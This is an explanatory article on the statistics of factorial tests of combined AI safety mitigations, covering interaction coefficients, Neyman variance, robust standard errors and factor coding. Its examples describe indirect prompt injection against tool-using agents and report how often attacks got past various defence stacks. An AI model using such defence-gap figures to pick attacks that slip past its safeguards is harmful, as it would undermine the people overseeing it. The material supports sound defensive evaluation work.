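# Interaction coefficients in factorial tests of combined AI safety mitigations: what randomisation and saturated regression justify

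## What a factorial test of combined safety mitigations measures

A safety mitigation is a measure meant to reduce an AI system's harmful behaviour or the effects of that behaviour. For a language model, it may be a safety prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's text), a classifier (a second model that flags harmful requests or answers) or a monitor (a program that reviews the system's actions and raises an alarm). A factorial test runs the system with every combination of mitigations on and off, and counts how often something harmful happens under each combination. Statisticians developed the design for agricultural experiments in the first half of the twentieth century. Analysts usually summarise the results with a regression, whose interaction coefficients describe how the effect of one mitigation changes when another is present.

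Developers already combine mitigations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers on the same conversation, each to detect a different kind of harm. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can immediately add instructions to the model's system prompt. Each layer adds computing costs and may disrupt harmless conversations, and Anthropic's classifiers have to limit both while processing trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

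A developer may test a classifier and a safety prompt separately and find that each works. Those tests don't show whether it is worth running both. The prompt may stop the same attacks as the classifier, in which case the second mitigation costs money and adds nothing. The two may instead stop different attacks, or one may interfere with the other, for instance by rewriting text that the other needs intact.

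### Why one at a time is not enough

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of defences for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email and file storage. The defences were meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working. One stack had four defences: a marker that labels outside text as untrusted, a filter that neutralises suspicious passages in tool outputs, a checker that reviews each tool call the agent proposes, and a stripper that removes command-like wording. They tested each combination on 240 attacked runs and 40 harmless tasks.

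| Defences on | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Marker only | 2.5% | 67.5% |
| Filter only | 9.2% | 72.5% |
| Checker only | 0.8% | 57.5% |
| Stripper only | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| All four | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| All but the marker | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| All but the filter | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All but the checker | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| All but the stripper | 0.4% | 57.5% |

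A developer who tested each defence alone would rate the marker highly, because it cuts attack success from 13.3% to 2.5%. A developer who started from the full stack and removed one defence at a time would discard the marker, because without it attack success stays at 0.0% and the agent completes more of its tasks. Neither developer has made a mistake, since the marker's measured effect depends on which other defences are present.

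Neither procedure tests a pair of defences. The four defences allow 16 combinations, and the ten in the table leave out all six pairs. One of those pairs is arguably the most attractive option. With only the marker and the checker on, 0.4% of attacks succeeded (one run in 240) and the agent completed 72.5% of the harmless tasks, compared with 5% under the full stack. Forty tasks is a small sample, and each task counts for 2.5 points, but the gap is far larger than that. Chen and colleagues have this result only because they ran every subset of the stack.

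Clinical psychologists know the problem from trials that remove a component from a therapy ("dismantling" studies) or add one to it. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, discuss a well-known dismantling trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. It compared behavioural activation alone, behavioural activation plus a second component, and the full package of three components. The trial found no significant difference between the three treatments, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation was all a patient needed. But every patient received behavioural activation, and the trial covered only three of the eight possible combinations. It could estimate what another component adds to behavioural activation, but not what that component does without behavioural activation or what behavioural activation itself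 does.

A safety test can look factorial but have the same kind of gap. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) ran a fixed set of attacks against four simulated chatbot services: one with no defences, one with a refusal filter, one with usage limits and one with a full stack. The scanner reported 40, 25, 6 and 0 security findings. But the full stack also had authentication on its tools and a scrubber for leaked credentials. No service had only the filter and the limits, so the test can't show how much of the fall to zero is due to that pair and how much to the extra controls. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a complete test, switching three parts of an agent defence on and off in every combination, over 1,167 cases.

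### Units, cells and potential outcomes

A cell is one combination of mitigation settings, such as A on and B off. Two mitigations give four cells, and $k$ mitigations give $2^k$, so ten would need 1,024. The unit is what the experimenter assigns to a cell. It can be a test case, a run or, when the mitigation changes how developers train the model, a whole training run.

From here on, we use an invented example in which A is a safety prompt and B is a classifier. A developer has 400 test cases, each a request that might draw a harmful answer, and plans to run each case once. The developer randomly assigns 100 cases to each of the four cells. A cell's failure rate is the share of its test cases with a harmful outcome.

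| Cell | Notation | Harmful runs out of 100 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mitigation | 00 | 40 | 0.40 |
| A only | 10 | 20 | 0.20 |
| B only | 01 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 11 | 5 | 0.05 |

Each test case has four potential outcomes, one for each cell it could be assigned to. $Y_i(ab)$ is the outcome of case $i$ with A at setting $a$ and B at setting $b$, where 1 means on and 0 means off. It equals 1 if the run would be harmful and 0 if not. The developer sees only one of the four outcomes.

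Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, used this idea to define factorial effects as comparisons among the potential outcomes of a finite set of units, whereas textbooks had tended to describe them as parameters of a regression model. This matters here because an effect defined by potential outcomes exists whether or not any regression model is true.

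This notation is valid only if a case's outcome can depend on its own cell but not on what happens to other cases. "Classifier on" must also mean the same thing for every case, so the threshold can't be strict on some days and lax on others. Real mitigations can violate these assumptions. One of Maiorano's usage limits allowed five requests a second from any one address, so whether a request was allowed depended on how many others had arrived just before it.

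Let $\bar Y(ab)$ be the average of $Y_i(ab)$ over all 400 cases. This is the failure rate the developer would find by running every case in that cell. The developer observes only the rate among the 100 cases assigned to the cell and uses it as an estimate of $\bar Y(ab)$. Random assignment justifies this estimate. Under complete randomisation, the experimenter fixes the number of cases in each cell beforehand and makes every possible assignment equally likely, so only chance can put too many of the hard cases in one cell. If the developer had sent the hardest requests to the cell with both mitigations on, its failure rate would have mixed up the strength of the mitigations with the difficulty of the requests.

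### Simple effects, main effects and the interaction

A simple effect is the effect of one mitigation with the others held at stated settings. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, call it a conditional effect and write it as a difference between two cell averages. With the observed failure rates in place of the averages, A's simple effects are

$$\bar Y(10)-\bar Y(00):\quad 0.20-0.40=-0.20 \quad\text{(B off)}$$

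$$\bar Y(11)-\bar Y(01):\quad 0.05-0.10=-0.05 \quad\text{(B on)}$$

and B's are

$$\bar Y(01)-\bar Y(00):\quad 0.10-0.40=-0.30 \quad\text{(A off)}$$

$$\bar Y(11)-\bar Y(10):\quad 0.05-0.20=-0.15 \quad\text{(A on)}$$

Negative numbers are good news, since the outcome is failure.

A main effect is a weighted average of a mitigation's simple effects over the settings of the others. The standard version weights them equally:

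$$\text{main effect of A}=\tfrac12\big[\bar Y(10)-\bar Y(00)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\bar Y(11)-\bar Y(01)\big]$$

This comes to $\tfrac12(-0.20)+\tfrac12(-0.05)=-0.125$. The same calculation for B gives $\tfrac12(-0.30)+\tfrac12(-0.15)=-0.225$.

Weighting A's simple effects equally is a convention. Zhao and Ding imagine a pilot for a rollout in which a third of the population will get B, so the sensible weights are two thirds for A's effect with B off and one third for its effect with B on. In the example, those weights would make A's main effect −0.15. For a developer who already runs the classifier on everything, the relevant number is the simple effect of −0.05, and neither average is of much use.

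A mitigation can also work better in its best case than its average effect suggests. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) reports a factorial study, unrelated to safety, of five changes to the design and training of small language models. One change, an extra gate in the model's attention layers, lowered prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline. Its average effect on the error across the combinations in the study was +0.0018, which is within the noise. A builder who read only the standalone result would expect a gain that mostly disappears when the gate is combined with the other changes.

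The interaction is the change in one mitigation's simple effect when another is switched on:

$$\big[\bar Y(11)-\bar Y(01)\big]-\big[\bar Y(10)-\bar Y(00)\big]=\bar Y(11)-\bar Y(10)-\bar Y(01)+\bar Y(00)$$

In the example, the interaction is $0.05-0.20-0.10+0.40=+0.15$. The value is the same whichever mitigation one starts from. Adding B changes A's simple effect from −0.20 to −0.05, and adding A changes B's from −0.30 to −0.15, so both change by +0.15. Dasgupta and colleagues divide the interaction by two, so their formula would give +0.075 for the same data.

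### Reading the sign

Alone, A removes 20 failures per 100 runs and B removes 30. If these effects added up, the two together would remove 50. They remove 35, and the shortfall of 15 per 100 runs is the interaction of +0.15. When the outcome is failure, a positive interaction therefore means that two mitigations together remove fewer failures than the sum of what each removes alone, and a negative one means that they remove more. An analyst who recorded safe runs as the outcome would get −0.15 from the same experiment. Some shortfall was unavoidable here because there were only 40 failures per 100 runs to remove.

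The interaction has a concrete interpretation in terms of potential outcomes if neither mitigation ever turns a harmless run into a harmful one. A case that would be harmful with no mitigation, and that either mitigation alone would stop, contributes $0-0-0+1=+1$ to the sum from which the interaction is calculated. A case that only the two mitigations together would stop contributes $0-1-1+1=-1$. All other cases contribute zero. The interaction is therefore the share of cases that either mitigation alone would stop minus the share that need both. The four failure rates do not determine the two shares separately. If the rates in the example were exact, the share that either alone would stop could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.20, and the share that need both could be anywhere from zero to 0.05.

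A positive interaction is not by itself a reason to drop a mitigation. The cell with both mitigations on has the lowest failure rate of the four, and adding A to a system that already has B halves failures, from 10 per 100 to 5. A would increase failures in B's presence only if the interaction exceeded +0.20, which would more than cancel the reduction A achieves alone.

Two pairs of defences tested by Chen and colleagues had the same combined attack success rate but very different interactions. The marker alone let through 2.5% of attacks, the checker alone 0.8%, and the two together 0.4%, against 13.3% with no defence, so their interaction is +10.4 percentage points. Delimiters around outside text let through 11.2% alone, a restriction on which tools the agent may use let through 4.2% alone, and the two together also let through 0.4%, for an interaction of −1.7 points. That interaction amounts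 to four runs in 240, so its sign is far from certain. The first pair overlaps heavily, while the second, if anything, does better than additive. A developer choosing between the pairs would learn much more from the attack success rates in the individual cells than from the interactions.

The cells for harmless use also matter. In the running example, whether five fewer failures per 100 justify keeping the safety prompt depends on how much harmless work the prompt causes the model to refuse or spoil. That loss can also depend on which other mitigations are in place. In the four-defence stack, no single defence brought task completion below 57.5%, but all four together brought it to 5%.

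### The saturated regression

With two mitigations, the usual regression is

$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_A A_i+\beta_B B_i+\beta_{AB}A_iB_i+e_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the observed outcome of case $i$, $A_i$ is 1 if the case ran with A on and 0 otherwise, $B_i$ does the same for B, and $e_i$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared $e_i$ as small as possible. The regression is saturated, meaning that it includes every main-effect and interaction term and so has one coefficient per cell. With four coefficients for four cells it reproduces the observed failure rates exactly:

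| Coefficient | Estimate | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | 0.40 | Failure rate with neither mitigation |
| $\beta_A$ | −0.20 | Simple effect of A with B off |
| $\beta_B$ | −0.30 | Simple effect of B with A off |
| $\beta_{AB}$ | +0.15 | Interaction |

Adding all four gives 0.05, the rate with both on. Three mitigations would need eight coefficients, one of them for the three-way interaction.

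Zhao and Ding show that with 0/1 coding, the coefficient on A is the simple effect of A with the other mitigation off (other codings change the coefficients). Analysts commonly misreport it as A's main effect. Someone who took −0.20 as the benefit of adding the safety prompt to a system that already has the classifier would overstate that benefit fourfold.

So far the regression is only arithmetic on four failure rates. Textbooks usually add a model in which the $e_i$ are random errors, unrelated to the mitigations and equally variable in every cell. Failure rates of 0.40 and 0.05 contradict the assumption of equal variability, because a yes-or-no outcome varies more the closer its rate is to one half. The developer can vouch only for the random assignment. The statistician David Freedman argued in 2008 that randomisation does not justify regression models. Zhao and Ding cite him when they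 set aside the ordinary standard errors, whose validity randomisation does not guarantee even with one treatment and one control. The question is whether random assignment alone makes the four coefficients and their margins of error trustworthy.

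## What randomisation proves about the saturated regression

Random assignment makes each of the four coefficients an unbiased estimate of an effect on the test cases. It also justifies their margins of error if the analyst uses robust standard errors and the test is large. Neither result requires the regression model to be true. The proof goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 paper on crop trials, published in Polish under the name Splawa-Neyman.

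### Neyman's urns

*On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990; partial English translation) describes a field of $m$ plots and several varieties of a crop. Each variety has an urn with one ball per plot, labelled with the plot and the yield that the variety would give there. Drawing a ball reveals that yield and removes the balls for the same plot from all the other urns, because a plot can grow only one variety. The yields on the balls are fixed before any draw, so the draws are the only source of chance.

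A factorial test of mitigations fits the same description, with test cases in place of plots and cells in place of varieties. The running example has four urns of 400 balls, and each ball is marked 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless). The developer draws 100 balls from each urn, which gives one ball for every test case, and the other 1,200 disappear unread.

Agricultural writers of the time often asserted that probability theory applied to field trials only if yields followed a bell curve. Splawa-Neyman called this a misunderstanding. The randomness he used comes from drawing balls from an urn, and the draw is random whatever numbers are on the balls. Safety tests with outcomes of 0 and 1 depend on this point because such outcomes can't follow a bell curve.

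### Why the estimated interaction is unbiased

Let $z$ stand for a cell (00, 10, 01 or 11), $N_z$ for the number of cases in it and $N$ for the total. Let $W_i(z)$ be 1 if case $i$ goes to cell $z$ and 0 if it goes elsewhere. The observed failure rate in the cell is then

$$\hat Y(z)=\frac{1}{N_z}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i(z)\,Y_i(z)$$

The potential outcomes $Y_i(z)$ are fixed, so only the $W_i(z)$ are random. Complete randomisation gives every case the same probability of landing in cell $z$, namely $N_z/N$, which is 100/400 in the example. Taking expectations therefore means replacing each $W_i(z)$ by $N_z/N$:

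$$E\big[\hat Y(z)\big]=\frac{1}{N_z}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{N_z}{N}\,Y_i(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i(z)=\bar Y(z)$$

The expectation here is an average over every assignment the developer could have drawn. For 400 cases in four cells of 100, there are about $10^{237}$ equally likely assignments. Some would put too many hard requests in a given cell and others too few, but these errors cancel exactly in the average over all assignments.

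The estimated interaction adds two cell averages and subtracts the other two. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the estimated interaction is also unbiased, and so are the estimated simple effects and main effects.

### Why the regression adds no assumptions

So far there has been no regression in the argument. It enters as a way of calculating the same numbers. The saturated regression assigns these fitted values to the four cells:

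| Cell | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| 00 | $\beta_0$ |
| 10 | $\beta_0+\beta_A$ |
| 01 | $\beta_0+\beta_B$ |
| 11 | $\beta_0+\beta_A+\beta_B+\beta_{AB}$ |

Any four fitted values are possible, because the analyst can choose $\beta_0$ to match the first, then $\beta_A$ to match the second, $\beta_B$ to match the third and $\beta_{AB}$ to match the last. Least squares therefore fits each cell separately. The fitted value in a cell is the number that minimises the sum of squared differences from the observed outcomes, which is their average. If 20 of a cell's 100 outcomes are 1 and the rest are 0, its fitted value is 0.20.

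This step assumes nothing about the outcomes, which could be zeros and ones, response times or losses in dollars, with different spreads in different cells. Lu (2016) proves the result for any number of factors and for cells of unequal size in *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for $2^K$ Factorial Designs*. Zhao and Ding describe the match between coefficients and cell averages as purely numeric. The match does require a saturated regression, because if the analyst drops the interaction term, the four fitted values can no longer equal every possible set of cell averages.

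$\hat\beta_{AB}$ equals the estimated interaction, so it is unbiased for the same reason. The argument does not use the textbook errors $e_i$ or the assumption that their variances are equal.

### The variance of the estimated interaction

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one experiment. How far off it is likely to be depends on how much it varies from one random assignment to another.

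Let $S^2(z)$ be the variance of the potential outcomes in cell $z$ over all $N$ cases, with $N-1$ as the divisor. For a yes-or-no outcome it equals $\frac{N}{N-1}\bar Y(z)\big(1-\bar Y(z)\big)$. Let $S(z,z')$ be the covariance, over the same cases, between the outcomes in two different cells. Under complete randomisation,

$$\operatorname{var}\big[\hat Y(z)\big]=\Big(\frac1{N_z}-\frac1N\Big)S^2(z),\qquad \operatorname{cov}\big[\hat Y(z),\hat Y(z')\big]=-\frac1N S(z,z')$$

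The first formula includes $-1/N$ because a cell that contained all $N$ cases would have no sampling error. The second has a minus sign because a hard request assigned to one cell can't also go to another, so when one cell gets more than its share of hard requests, the others tend to get fewer.

Now give each cell average the sign it has in the interaction: $c_z=+1$ for 11 and 00, and $c_z=-1$ for 10 and 01. The variance of the estimate $\hat\tau$ is

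$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\tau)=\sum_z\Big(\frac1{N_z}-\frac1N\Big)S^2(z)-\frac1N\sum_{z\neq z'}c_zc_{z'}S(z,z')$$

Every case also has an interaction of its own,

$$\tau_i=Y_i(11)-Y_i(10)-Y_i(01)+Y_i(00)$$

The usual rule for the variance of a sum gives the variance of the $\tau_i$ across cases as

$$S^2_\tau=\sum_zS^2(z)+\sum_{z\neq z'}c_zc_{z'}S(z,z')$$

These are exactly the terms that carry the factor $-1/N$ above. Collecting them leaves

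$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\tau)=\sum_z\frac{S^2(z)}{N_z}-\frac{S^2_\tau}{N}$$

Neyman had derived the version for two varieties. Dasgupta and colleagues extended it to factorial designs with cells of equal size, and Lu extended it to designs with unequal cells. Both divide the two-factor interaction by two, so the first sum in their papers is multiplied by one quarter.

### The term that the data cannot supply

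Estimating the first sum is easy. The sample variance $s^2(z)$ among the cases in a cell is an unbiased estimate of $S^2(z)$.

The developer cannot, however, estimate the second term from the test. $S^2_\tau$ measures how much the interaction varies from case to case, and calculating $\tau_i$ for even one case requires all four of its outcomes. The test gives only one outcome per case, so adding more cases doesn't help.

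The four failure rates bound $S^2_\tau$ but don't determine it. They also don't determine how many cases either mitigation alone would stop or how many need both. If the rates in the example are exact and neither mitigation ever causes a failure, $S^2_\tau$ can lie anywhere between about 0.128 and 0.228.

Splawa-Neyman met this problem as a correlation, $r$, between the yields of two varieties on the same plot. He had no direct way of calculating it, so he advised setting it to 1, the value that gives the largest variance. Today's analysts do much the same when they drop the term $S^2_\tau/N$ altogether. What remains is the Neyman estimate of the variance:

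$$\widehat{\operatorname{var}}(\hat\tau)=\sum_z\frac{s^2(z)}{N_z}=\sum_z\frac{\hat Y(z)\big(1-\hat Y(z)\big)}{N_z-1}$$

The last expression holds for yes-or-no outcomes. For the running example it gives:

| Cell | Failure rate | Rate × (1 − rate) | Divided by 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.40 | 0.2400 | 0.002424 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.1600 | 0.001616 |
| 01 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.000909 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.000480 |
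| Sum | | 0.5375 | 0.005429 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.005429, or 0.0737.

A variance can't be negative, so dropping $S^2_\tau/N$ can only make the answer too large. Statisticians call such an estimate conservative. It is conservative on average over assignments, but in a particular experiment it may still fall below the true variance.

Splawa-Neyman conjectured that conservative standard deviations had often led experimenters to dismiss real differences between crop varieties as chance. In a safety test, the corresponding mistake is to overlook a real interaction between mitigations.

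### How conservative the standard error is

The dropped term is zero only if every case has the same interaction, a condition that Dasgupta and colleagues call strict additivity. This is close to impossible with yes-or-no outcomes. Each case's interaction $\tau_i$ is then a whole number between −2 and 2, so 400 cases can't all have an interaction of 0.15.

Lu (2017), in *Sharpening randomization-based causal inference for $2^2$ factorial designs with binary outcomes*, used this to correct the variance estimate. If whole numbers average 0.15, their variance is smallest when 15% of them are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives $0.15\times0.85=0.1275$. On the scale used here, $S^2_\tau$ is therefore at least about $|\tau|(1-|\tau|)$ whenever the average interaction $\tau$ lies between −1 and 1. An analyst can estimate this minimum, divide it by $N$, and subtract the result from the usual variance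 estimate. In the running example, that cuts the estimated variance by 5.9% and the standard error from 0.0737 to 0.0715.

Lu generated 5,000 hypothetical sets of results for an experiment of this size, with 100 units in each of four cells, and applied the correction to a main effect. The correction reduced the estimated variance by less than 1% in 13% of the sets, by more than 10% in another 13%, and by about 20.5% at most. Lu also proved that no larger correction is safe without further information, because some set of potential outcomes with the same failure rates attains the minimum.

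The remaining conservatism depends on facts the developer can't observe. If neither mitigation ever causes a failure and the rates in the example are exact, the true standard error lies between 0.069 and 0.071, so the usual estimate is 3% to 6% too large. If the mitigations sometimes cause failures, the true value could be as low as 0.053. Lu's 2017 paper gives an invented example of 16 units in which the treatments help some units and hurt others with almost no pattern. In that example, the usual estimate overstates the variance of the interaction by 31.6% and that of one main effect by 52.5%.

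The usual estimate overstates the variance by less, on average, as the number of factors $K$ grows, at least in a simplified case that Dasgupta and colleagues worked out. They assumed that outcomes have the same variance in every cell and the same correlation $\rho$ between any two cells. The true variance is then a fraction $1-(1-\rho)/2^K$ of the usual estimate's average. With $\rho=0.5$, the fraction is 0.875 for two factors and 0.984 for five. Failure rates that range from 0.40 to 0.05 don't satisfy the equal-variance assumption, so these figures are only a rough guide for mitigations.

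### Robust standard errors

A developer who fits the regression in standard software doesn't need to program the Neyman estimate, because the robust standard error is almost the same thing. Its general formula for the variances and covariances of the coefficients is

$$(X^\top X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\,\hat e_i^{\,2}\Big)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

Here $x_i$ lists the values of the regression terms for case $i$, $X$ is the table with these lists as rows, and $\hat e_i$ is the residual, the gap between the observed outcome and the fitted value. This formula uses each squared residual as a crude estimate of the variance for that case, whereas the ordinary formula pools all the residuals to estimate one common variance.

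In a saturated regression the residual is just the outcome minus its cell average, and the matrix algebra collapses. The estimated variance of a single cell average becomes the sum of squared residuals in the cell divided by $N_z^2$. Neyman's version divides the same sum by $N_z(N_z-1)$. The robust figure is therefore the Neyman figure multiplied by

$$\frac{N_z-1}{N_z}=1-\frac{1}{N_z}$$

Zhao and Ding proved this relation for any number of two-level factors, provided each cell has at least two units. It concerns the basic robust estimate, HC0 (for "heteroscedasticity-consistent", meaning that it allows for unequal variances).

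The HC2 version removes the discrepancy. It divides each squared residual by one minus the case's leverage, which is how much the case's fitted value changes per unit change in its own outcome. Each fitted value here is the average of $N_z$ outcomes in a cell, so the leverage is $1/N_z$, and dividing by $1-1/N_z$ cancels the factor above. Lu proved that the HC2 and Neyman estimates are identical.

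HC2 is a better default than HC0, which understates the Neyman variance in small cells. The understatement is 20% with five cases in each cell and 50% with two, which can exceed the safety margin from the dropped term. The choice makes little difference in the running example, where the standard error is 0.0733 under HC0 and 0.0737 under HC2.

These results came in stages. In *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference*, Ding (2014) credits several earlier writers with showing that robust standard errors correct the regression analysis of an experiment with one treatment and one control group. Dasgupta and colleagues (2015) built the theory for factorial designs with equal cells, and Lu (2016) added unequal cells and the link to HC2. Lu also noted that with equal cells the ordinary standard error of the interaction agrees with the robust one. This agreement doesn't extend to simple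 effects. Zhao and Ding later covered regressions that leave terms out and other ways of coding the factors.

### When the 95% interval is valid

The usual interval, called a Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The figure of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, so the estimate must be roughly normally distributed over repeated assignments, though the outcomes needn't be. Splawa-Neyman reported fair agreement with the normal distribution in practice but admitted that he had no proper justification for relying on it.

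Zhao and Ding justify the 95% confidence interval using a central limit theorem for finite populations that Xinran Li and Peng Ding published in 2017. They consider a sequence of ever larger experiments with the same cells. Each cell must have at least two units, and its share of all units must approach a value strictly between zero and one. The averages, variances and covariances of the potential outcomes must approach finite values. The largest squared distance between any unit's outcome and the average must also become negligible compared with $N$, so that no outlier dominates. In the limit, the interval then covers the true effect in at least 95% of assignments.

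The condition on outliers holds automatically for yes-or-no outcomes, because an outcome coded 0 or 1 can't be more than 1 away from the average. It could fail for a measure such as money lost per incident, where one catastrophic case may outweigh thousands of harmless ones.

A theorem about limits doesn't establish that 100 cases per cell are enough. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) provides some evidence. It reanalyses a pilot study in which 96 California lawyers received an email asking for help with a drink-driving charge. The sender's apparent race, gender and income varied in all eight combinations, with 12 lawyers in each, and the outcome was whether the lawyer replied. The bell-curve approximation gave 768 lawyers as the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting all three of the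 biggest effects, and simulating the random assignment directly gave 720. The two figures are close, which is reassuring for cells of about 90 units, but reply rates in the pilot ranged from 17% to 50%, and safety tests often have much rarer outcomes.

The standard error is unreliable when failures are rare. A cell with no failures has a sample variance of zero and adds nothing to the standard error, as if the developer knew its failure rate exactly. Chen and colleagues saw no successful attacks in 240 runs with all four of their defences on, but a stack that let through 1% of attacks would produce this result about 9% of the time.

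Randomisation also supports a test that needs no large-sample approximation, which Ronald Fisher devised and Dasgupta and colleagues extended to factorial designs. The analyst starts from a hypothesis that specifies every factorial effect for every case, uses it to fill in the missing potential outcomes, redraws the assignment many times and checks how often the estimate is at least as extreme as the observed one. This works well for the hypothesis that no mitigation changes any outcome. It is much less useful for building an interval around an estimated interaction of 0.15, because filling in the outcomes would require every case to have the same fractional interaction, and a case that is either harmful or harmless can't have one.

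### The interval for the running example

With 100 cases per cell and failure rates between 0.05 and 0.40, the bell curve should be a reasonable approximation. The 95% interval for the interaction is

$$0.15\pm1.96\times0.0737\quad=\quad 0.006\ \text{to}\ 0.294$$

HC0 gives the same interval to three decimal places, and Lu's correction narrows it to between 0.010 and 0.290. If the developer repeated the assignment many times with the same 400 cases, at least about 95% of such intervals would contain the true interaction.

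The interval barely excludes zero. The safety prompt and the classifier probably overlap, but the shortfall could be anywhere from less than one to 29 failures per 100 runs.

The same method works for any other combination of cell averages. With B off, A's simple effect is −0.20 (interval −0.325 to −0.075), so the prompt clearly helps when it is the only mitigation. With B on, the effect is −0.05 (interval −0.123 to +0.023), so a developer who already runs the classifier can't rule out that the prompt adds nothing or even does slight harm. A's effect with B on is probably a more useful finding than the interaction, and its standard error is 0.037, half that of the interaction.

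### Where the proof stops

These results apply only to the 400 cases in the test. Pashley and colleagues count it as a strength that the method doesn't require units to be a random sample from a larger population, since in most social science experiments they aren't. But the interval's guarantee doesn't extend to requests outside the test.

If the 400 cases are themselves a random sample from a much larger pool, the estimate is also unbiased for the pool, but it varies more because a different sample would have had a different true interaction. On average the extra variance is $S^2_\tau/N$, the term that the developer dropped. The standard error of 0.0737 is then about right for the pool, with no safety margin. A developer who wrote the test requests by hand, or collected attacks that had worked before, has no such pool to generalise to.

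The proof also covers only the versions of the model and mitigations that were tested. Retraining the model or changing the classifier's threshold creates a new set of potential outcomes, and the original randomisation guarantees nothing about them.

The guarantee also fails if the assignment wasn't random. Suppose the developer runs the cell with no mitigations in March and the other three in April, after an update to the model. The saturated regression still reproduces the four failure rates exactly and reports robust standard errors, but its output doesn't show that the first rate comes from the model before the update. Zhao and Ding point out that the validity of the intervals depends on the assignment mechanism, even though the arithmetic identity holds under any mechanism.

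Other random schemes need their own variance formulas. A developer might randomise separately within groups of similar requests (a blocked design), or run every request in every cell, so that no outcome goes unobserved. Statisticians have worked out formulas for many of these schemes. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (Chang and Li, 2026) lists results for blocked, matched-pair and split-plot experiments, and adds one for screening designs, which can cover 11 factors with only 12 combinations. The variance for screening designs has the same two parts as Neyman's, including the one that nobody can estimate, but the paper derives it for main effects only.

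## How coding and outcome scale change the interaction coefficient

Randomisation makes each coefficient of the saturated regression an unbiased estimate of some effect, but the coding of "on" and "off" determines which effect. Most software uses 1 and 0. An analyst can also centre the factors by subtracting one half, which makes them +½ and −½, or use +1 and −1, as textbooks on experimental design often do. The four failure rates of the running example (0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05) then give three sets of coefficients:

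| Coefficient | Coded 1 and 0 | Coded +½ and −½ | Coded +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.40 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| A (safety prompt) | −0.20 | −0.125 | −0.0625 |
| B (classifier) | −0.30 | −0.225 | −0.1125 |
| AB | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.0375 |

All three regressions reproduce the same four rates. With +1/−1 coding, for example, the rate with both mitigations on is 0.1875 − 0.0625 − 0.1125 + 0.0375 = 0.05.

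### What each coding estimates

Zhao and Ding explain the differences with what they call a location shift. The analyst picks two numbers between 0 and 1, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, and replaces the factors by $A'=A-\delta_A$ and $B'=B-\delta_B$. Substituting $A=A'+\delta_A$ and $B=B'+\delta_B$ into the 0/1 regression and collecting terms gives

$$\text{coefficient on }A'=\beta_A+\delta_B\,\beta_{AB},\qquad \text{coefficient on }B'=\beta_B+\delta_A\,\beta_{AB},\qquad \text{coefficient on }A'B'=\beta_{AB}$$

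Since $\beta_{AB}$ is the difference between A's two simple effects, the coefficient on $A'$ is a weighted average of them, with weight $\delta_B$ on the effect with B on and $1-\delta_B$ on the effect with B off. With no shift in B, the coefficient is −0.20, the effect of the prompt when the classifier is off. A shift of one half weights the two effects equally and gives the standard main effect of −0.125. A shift of 1 gives −0.05, the effect of the prompt when the classifier is on. The shift in A does not change this coefficient.

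Adding a constant to a factor's codes does not change the interaction coefficient, but rescaling the codes does. When off is coded −1 and on is coded +1, the two codes are 2 apart, compared with 1 for centred factors. The coefficients on A and B are therefore half as large as with centred factors, and the coefficient on their product is a quarter as large.

The standard error of the interaction shrinks by the same factor, from 0.0737 to 0.0184, so the estimate is 2.04 standard errors from zero under every coding. But the coefficient of A is 3.1 standard errors from zero with 0/1 coding, 3.4 with centred factors, and 1.3 when the shift in B is 1. Two analysts with the same data can therefore disagree about whether "A is significant" because they have tested different effects.

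CADIO's *What is gained by using effect coding rather than dummy coding* warns that two definitions of the interaction are in wide use and that authors rarely distinguish them, which has caused much confusion about the power to detect interactions. Dasgupta and colleagues, for instance, report half the change in a simple effect, whereas an analyst who uses +1 and −1 coding must multiply the printed coefficient of +0.0375 by four to recover the full change.

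The factor of two matters in Sengupta's study of language-model training, which reports interactions in the halved form. The largest is +0.0122, between a different optimiser and a hybrid architecture, and the hybrid's average effect on prediction error is −0.0365. If effects involving three or more changes are negligible, the hybrid lowers the error by about 0.049 with the old optimiser and 0.024 with the new one, so the new optimiser halves the hybrid's benefit even though the interaction looks small. Sengupta notes that the largest interaction, even with a margin for noise, stays below the study's practical bound of 0.02, but the corresponding change in the hybrid's benefit is about 0.024, which is above it.

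### Matching the weights to a deployment

The location shift lets a developer estimate the effect that a planned deployment calls for. Suppose the classifier will run on 90% of traffic. Setting $\delta_B=0.9$ makes the coefficient on A equal to

$$0.1\times(-0.20)+0.9\times(-0.05)=-0.065$$

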